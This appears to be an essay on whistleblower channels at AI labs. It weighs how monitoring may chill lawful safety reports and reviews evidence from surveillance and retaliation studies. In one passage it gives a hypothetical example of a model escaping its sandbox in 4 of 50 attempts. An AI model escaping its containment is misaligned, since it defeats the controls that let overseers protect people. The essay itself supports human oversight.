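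An engineer could report concerns to an internal safety team instead of their manager. California law protects reports to colleagues who have authority to investigate or correct a problem, so a lab should give the team that authority in writing. If the team can only pass concerns back to the product group, reporting to it would do little except let another person know the employee's name.

Outside auditors could also check whether the existing channels work. American standards already require financial auditors to ask management about tips and complaints concerning the company's accounts. An auditor at an AI developer could ask for the full list of safety reports, choose ten and follow each one from the first message to the final decision. It could also send a test report, as Soltes did. For the altered evaluation, the auditor could compare the draft with the final version without learning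 who had complained.

Employees should be careful about reporting concerns to the auditor, because it is not a regulator and it is doubtful that California's statutes would count it as someone inside the company with authority to act. The lab could reduce this risk by naming the auditor as an official recipient in its policy and promising not to ask who spoke to it. Rules like those OpenAI set for Apollo Research would defeat the purpose, because the company could learn who had raised a concern.

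The auditor's staff may need protection too. As Gitau and colleagues point out, the federal bill leaves these employees as exposed as outside evaluators, and the auditor would want the lab to renew its contract.

### Designing a channel that security can accept

A lab can design its reporting form so that people cite documents instead of copying them, with fields for a title, version and location and no option to attach files. The hotline's operator then doesn't hold copies of the lab's confidential documents. But the person at the lab who receives the report would need access to restricted projects to read the cited documents, so the lab would have to vet and monitor that person carefully.

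The recipient of internal reports should not work for Security or for the managers who decide when to release models. A board committee or an outside ombudsperson would be more independent, but would know less about the technology and cost more. Sending reports to a recipient outside Security could also delay the response if a colleague were stealing model weights. The lab could deal with this by requiring the recipient to alert Security immediately about theft, without naming the reporter.

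Labs should also forbid anyone to try to identify an anonymous reporter. Exempting the hotline from ordinary monitoring helps, but investigators could still infer who made a report from the list of people who opened a document. The rule would need an exception for threats of violence or serious crimes, and a board committee could approve each use of the exception. Someone who invents an accusation might escape discipline under this rule, but a false report that nobody can verify should do limited damage if the lab investigates before it acts.

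A lab can also keep a report's timing from revealing its author. The hotline's operator could hold ordinary reports for a random period of up to a week before passing them on, so that an employee's visit to the hotline on Tuesday no longer matches a complaint that arrives on Wednesday. Urgent reports would have to skip the delay, so their authors would be easier to identify.

The lab could better protect anonymity by requiring all 22 people who worked on the evaluation to complete the same short form before each release. Any concerns entered on the form would go to the independent recipient, and opening it would then not reveal who had complained. The forms would take time, and many people would tick "no concerns" without thinking. The lab should also promise not to use that answer against anyone who speaks up later, because an employee may notice the problem only after signing.

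Publishing the number of reports would show whether people use these channels. NAVEX's customers typically receive about 1.6 reports a year for every 100 employees, most of them about ordinary workplace matters. At that rate, a lab with 5,000 staff would receive about 80 a year, and one that received only three would have reason to check whether its hotline works. Only a handful of the 80 might concern safety, so publishing an entry such as "one report from the evaluation team in March" could expose the person who made it. A lab can avoid this by publishing yearly totals for the whole company and giving the details only to the board and the auditor.

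## Chilling effects on dissent: definition and evidence

A chilling effect occurs when people withhold lawful speech because they fear being watched or punished. Exempting hotlines from monitoring and delaying reports to hide who wrote them cost a lab money and somewhat weaken its security. These measures are worthwhile only if fear of being identified stops employees from reporting.

It is a chilling effect when a researcher sees a model escape its sandbox in 4 of 50 attempts but doesn't tell the Attorney General for fear that Security will search their laptop. If an engineer decides not to sell training code to a competitor because the lab would notice the download, monitoring has worked as intended, and the engineer's restraint is not a chilling effect.

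Employees may stay silent for reasons unrelated to monitoring. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes, doubt that regulators will investigate, or fear retaliation. Publicity might help an employee who has never heard of the state's hotline, but removing all monitoring would not.

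Companies and employees will sometimes disagree about whether an employee's silence is harmful. If a safety researcher stops discussing test methods with an outside evaluator, the lab may think a leak was prevented, while the researcher may think a valuable conversation about safety was lost. Who is right depends on what the researcher would have said.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) describes two main accounts of why people go quiet. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1978 that people avoid lawful acts because they fear punishment and do not trust the legal system to recognise their innocence. The privacy law scholar Daniel Solove put more weight on the atmosphere that surveillance creates, in which people conform to avoid being labelled or having their information exposed. A firm promise not to retaliate might reassure an employee who fears wrongful punishment, but it would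 do less for one who doesn't want the security team to think of them as someone to watch.

### Counting reports that nobody made

Suppose a lab installs behaviour analytics and the number of safety reports falls from 20 to 12 the following year. Employees may have become afraid to report concerns, but the models may also have become safer, or the two people who complained most may have left. The lab's records include only the reports it received, so they don't show whether employees withheld any.

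Researchers can instead ask employees whether fear has silenced them, but Solove pointed out that anyone can claim a chilling effect if researchers take people's word for it, and almost nobody can provide proof if they demand it. In a 2013 survey of American writers, 28% said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. Penney warns that people tend to express more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows. A survey at a lab could also understate the effect, because an employee who fears monitoring may not admit it to the employer who sent the survey.

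No one appears to have published a representative survey of AI lab staff on whether monitoring has stopped them from raising a concern. The evidence therefore comes from other settings and from what individual employees have said and done.

### The argument

The case for a chilling effect at AI labs has four premises:

1. Staff know that the lab can see much of what they do.
2. They cannot reliably tell which reports the lab will treat as leaks.
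3. The punishment for a leak is severe.
4. People who face a severe punishment and an unclear rule avoid lawful acts that come close to breaking it.

If these are true, measures against leaks will also reduce lawful reports.

The fourth premise is stronger for whistleblowers than for thieves. Suppose an employee with $2 million in equity believes a lawful report carries a 5% chance of being dismissed and losing that equity. The expected loss is $100,000, and the employee usually gains nothing personally from reporting. A thief facing the same risk may have a buyer offering far more than that. A security programme could therefore deter many cautious whistleblowers but few determined thieves.

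### Do staff know the rules?

Labs tell their staff about monitoring, partly because the law often requires it. OpenAI employees will also have read that the company asked three colleagues to unlock their personal phones. But people get used to being watched, and some researchers Penney cites expect any chilling effect to fade as a result.

The rules are clearer for some kinds of disclosure than for others. OpenAI's written policy lets staff go to a government agency without telling the company, so an employee who reports a plain violation of law to the Attorney General has little reason to think the report is forbidden. The rules on talking to outside safety researchers are much less clear. Nolan observes that OpenAI was drawing a line between sanctioned and unsanctioned sharing just as the industry was starting to let outside groups in. After their dismissal, Korbak and colleagues wrote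 that if normal conduct could become grounds for dismissal within a month, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is".

OpenAI's November rules for four outside assessors removed only some of this uncertainty. The second premise is therefore strongest for informal exchanges with other outside experts, which American whistleblower law generally doesn't protect. A lab could clear up much of the confusion by publishing examples of what staff may discuss.

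### How severe is the punishment?

An employee dismissed from a lab can lose their salary, unvested shares and, in some cases, the right to stay in the country. The argument depends on how often this happens to people who made lawful reports, which nobody outside the labs knows.

Figures from other industries are discouraging. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, covers up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for allegedly defrauding the US government. More than a third reported that their employer had fired them. The sample probably overstates the danger, because people whose managers fixed the problem had less reason to sue. But prospective whistleblowers are more likely to hear about lawsuits than about problems fixed internally, so the figure may be a fair guide to the risk they perceive.

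### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, which revealed that the American government was collecting internet communications on a vast scale. Penney used the timing of these reports to test whether people start avoiding sensitive subjects after learning of surveillance. He counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", from January 2012 to August 2014. A separate survey of 415 internet users confirmed that people considered these topics sensitive.

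Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the revelations, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million, but readership might have been falling already. Penney therefore fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them at that point. The gap was about 995,000 views a month, more than 30% of the May total. When he left out the article on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during two wars in Gaza, the drop was just under 25%. Views of the remaining 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month before the revelations and fell by about 26,000 a month afterwards.

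Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped in June 2013, by about 15%. Subtracting that drop leaves a fall of roughly 10 percentage points that might be due to surveillance. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with a group of articles on domestic security. The sensitive articles showed a clear drop, while the drop in the comparison group disappeared once he corrected for each month's figure depending on the previous month's.

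The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the study's careful method but points out that it counted only desktop views, while readers were moving to phones. This weakens the evidence for a lasting decline, especially since Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices. The move to phones doesn't explain the sudden drop in June as well, because it was gradual. Penney also acknowledges that he had no true control group and could not tell whether people read the same material elsewhere.

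The study is reasonably good evidence that awareness of surveillance can make people avoid something lawful, even when nobody is likely to punish them. A lab employee has more to fear than a Wikipedia reader, because their employer knows who they are and can fire them. But an employee who has seen a dangerous test result has a much stronger reason to act than a reader curious about dirty bombs.

### Retaliation and complaints about workplace safety

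Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied how actual workplace safety complaints changed when unemployment benefits rose sharply. Higher benefits make losing a job less costly, so they should encourage workers who fear retaliation to complain and have little effect on those who don't. Complaints to the regulator increased, mostly at firms where retaliation seemed more likely because they had poor employee relations and weak internal controls.

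Inspectors also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the extra complaints had merit. An earlier version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. If so, fear of losing their jobs stops workers from making about 27% of the complaints they would otherwise make (36.9 out of 136.9).

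That estimate extrapolates from the effect of a partial change to predict the effect of an untested law. It also comes from ordinary workplaces, where unemployment benefits replace a meaningful share of pay. A few hundred dollars a week would do little to reassure a researcher with millions in equity. The broader finding should still apply to AI labs, because it depends on people weighing the consequences of losing their jobs.

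Protection from dismissal also seems to make workplaces safer. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) compared American states that adopted, at different times, a court-made ban on firing workers for blowing the whistle or claiming compensation for injuries. Fifteen states had adopted it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Adoption reduced injuries and illnesses by 11% to 13%, starting the following year. The study can't show how much of the reduction came from whistleblowing, since employers also had to worry about more compensation claims.

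Under the court-made rule, workers could win punitive damages. State statutes had less consistent effects and worked better where employers faced larger penalties. This is a reason to doubt that SB 53's fine of up to $10,000 for retaliation will reassure many employees, although they can also sue under that law.

### Research on monitored employees

Most research on workplace monitoring measures performance or stress. In 2022 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined the results of 94 samples of workers. They found a small increase in stress with electronic monitoring and no sign that it improved performance. Stress might make people less willing to speak up, but the analysis did not test this.

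Ethan Bernstein's 2012 experiment took place at a mobile phone factory in China, where workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but hid them when managers were watching, to avoid having to explain themselves. When the factory put curtains around some production lines, output on those lines rose by as much as 10% to 15%. The workers had been hiding improvements that their employer would have welcomed. A researcher might similarly avoid writing down an early doubt about a model if someone in Security could read it before the researcher had time to check it.

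None of these studies directly measures whether monitoring at work reduces lawful safety reports. Penney links surveillance to what people read, and Heese and Pérez-Cavazos link the cost of dismissal to complaints. Combining the two findings is reasonable, but the size of the combined effect at an AI lab is unknown.

### What lab employees have said

The most direct claims come from the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". According to NPR, Wang posted that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

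The three dismissed employees know many people at the company and are well placed to hear whether they are frightened. They also have an interest in portraying their dismissal as harmful, and they wrote within days of it, when shock would have been greatest. OpenAI's denial doesn't settle the matter either, because even if it had good reasons for dismissing all three, colleagues who don't know those reasons may still be afraid.

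### The petition and other open dissent

OpenAI's defenders can point out that its staff often speak in public. In July 2026, 394 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition warning that AI development might accelerate beyond human control. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, added a comment describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". If staff were generally too frightened to mention catastrophe, they would not have signed such a petition.

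But the petition is weak evidence that staff feel free to oppose their employer. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that it did not ask any company to slow down at that point. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed it, as did Anthropic's chief executive, so employees of those companies who signed were agreeing with their leaders. OpenAI also published a statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, supporting the petition's aim.

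Signing with hundreds of colleagues is also safer than reporting alone, since a lab cannot easily dismiss 394 people. The petition appeared two months before the dismissals, so it cannot show how staff felt afterwards.

A letter from early 2026 is better evidence of open dissent, because employees were pressing their employers over a pending business decision. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military uses of AI while their companies were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Its stated aim was to create "shared understanding and solidarity". However, the employees did not need to disclose anything confidential to make their case, whereas someone reporting a failed safety test usually does.

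The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter criticised the labs' treatment of critics more directly. All four current OpenAI employees who signed it did so anonymously. That is what one would expect if people put their names to their views only when their managers agree, though four people are a very small sample.

Resignations are even harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon spoke freely about Anthropic, but only after he had quit. A chilling effect on people who stay could explain this, but so could his having come to think that working there was wrong.

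### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some of the article's sources thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

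The article appeared almost eight weeks after OpenAI's dismissals became public, so the dismissals had not silenced everyone. But the sources went to a journalist and withheld their names. Fear may have driven them away from channels where the company might identify them. Or they may have raised their concerns openly at work, lost the argument and then tried to put pressure on their managers from outside. The article doesn't establish which, and some of its sources may not have been employees.

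The sources' complaints about executives suggest that employees may also not report internally because it seems pointless. An employee who thinks the leadership already knows the danger and will release the model anyway has little reason to use the hotline, even if it fully protects their identity.

This evidence makes a general silence at the labs very unlikely. Staff discuss catastrophic risk constantly, often with their employers' approval. A narrower chilling effect is plausible among named employees who have specific, confidential evidence that contradicts what their managers say. Regulators most need reports from these employees, but public petitions are almost no help in estimating how many such reports are missing.

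### Leaks can also silence people

Companies have a serious counter-argument that leaks themselves discourage frank speech. If a newspaper quotes an evaluator's internal memo calling a model's safeguards "useless", the evaluator will probably describe problems less bluntly in the next memo. Colleagues may stop writing such memos and talk in person instead, and managers may cut the list of readers from 200 to 20. Fewer people then learn about the danger, so fewer can report it through any channel.

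In November 2019 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cut the company's weekly all-staff meetings to one a month and limited the topics, partly because employees kept sharing the discussions with outsiders. Staff had used these meetings to question executives. Some suspected that the leaks were an excuse, since many of the questions had become hostile.

Leaks can also damage safety work, as Korbak and colleagues said of the article about Astra. Negotiations over shared limits depend on rival labs trusting each other with sensitive information. Even a leak intended to promote safety can make these negotiations harder.

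The argument applies most strongly to leaks to the press. A confidential report to a regulator doesn't itself make internal memos public, although it may lead to a lawsuit that does. Fear of lawsuits also makes companies cautious about what they write down. Evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google showed that the company had trained staff to avoid certain terms in writing and had let many internal chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours.

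Rewards for external reporting may add to the problem. Research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan, described in McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, suggests that very large payments can discourage communication inside a company and so delay fixes. This is a reason to be careful with proposals to give AI whistleblowers a share of fines, but they should still be protected from dismissal, since that protection doesn't involve paying people to report.

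It is also hard to tell whether people stop writing frankly because of a leak or because of the investigation that follows. An evaluator may fear that a colleague will pass a memo to a reporter, or that the security team will read it while looking for the reporter's source. If the second fear is stronger, a more aggressive investigation will make people less candid. Companies have published no more evidence of how much leaks reduce candour than employees have of how much investigations do.

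### Data that would settle the matter

A lab that introduces new monitoring could start with half its offices and compare the number of safety reports from each half. Suppose staff in each half made 40 reports the year before, and afterwards staff in the monitored half make 28 and those in the other half make 38. Reports fell by ten more in the monitored offices, a quarter of their original number. But this result would prove little, because the difference would typically vary by about 12 by chance even if monitoring had no effect. Ten comparisons of the same size with the same results would give a combined difference of 100 and a typical chance variation of about 38, which would be fairly convincing evidence. Labs would therefore have to pool their figures, perhaps through an outside auditor.

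An anonymous survey could reach people who never reported their concerns. To protect them further, researchers could use a list experiment, in which nobody has to admit to anything directly. Half the staff receive four harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend", and say only how many are true of them. The other half receive the same four statements plus one more: "I held back a safety concern because I feared being identified." If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.12, the estimate would be that about 12% of staff have held back a concern for that reason. With 2,500 people in each group, this estimate would normally be accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

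Another group could receive a different fifth statement, "I avoided writing down a safety concern because a colleague might leak it." Comparing the results would show whether more people at that lab hold back concerns because of monitoring or because of leaks.

The best approach would be for an auditor to choose 30 serious incidents from a lab's records, find out who knew about each one at the time, and ask them in confidence whether they raised it and, if not, why. Unlike a count of reports, this would show how many times someone could have reported. If staff raised 27 of the 30, the lab could reasonably say that its people speak up. If they raised 12, and most of those who stayed silent mentioned fear of an investigation, the lab would have evidence of a chilling effect. The method would still miss any incident kept out of the records by everyone who knew about it.
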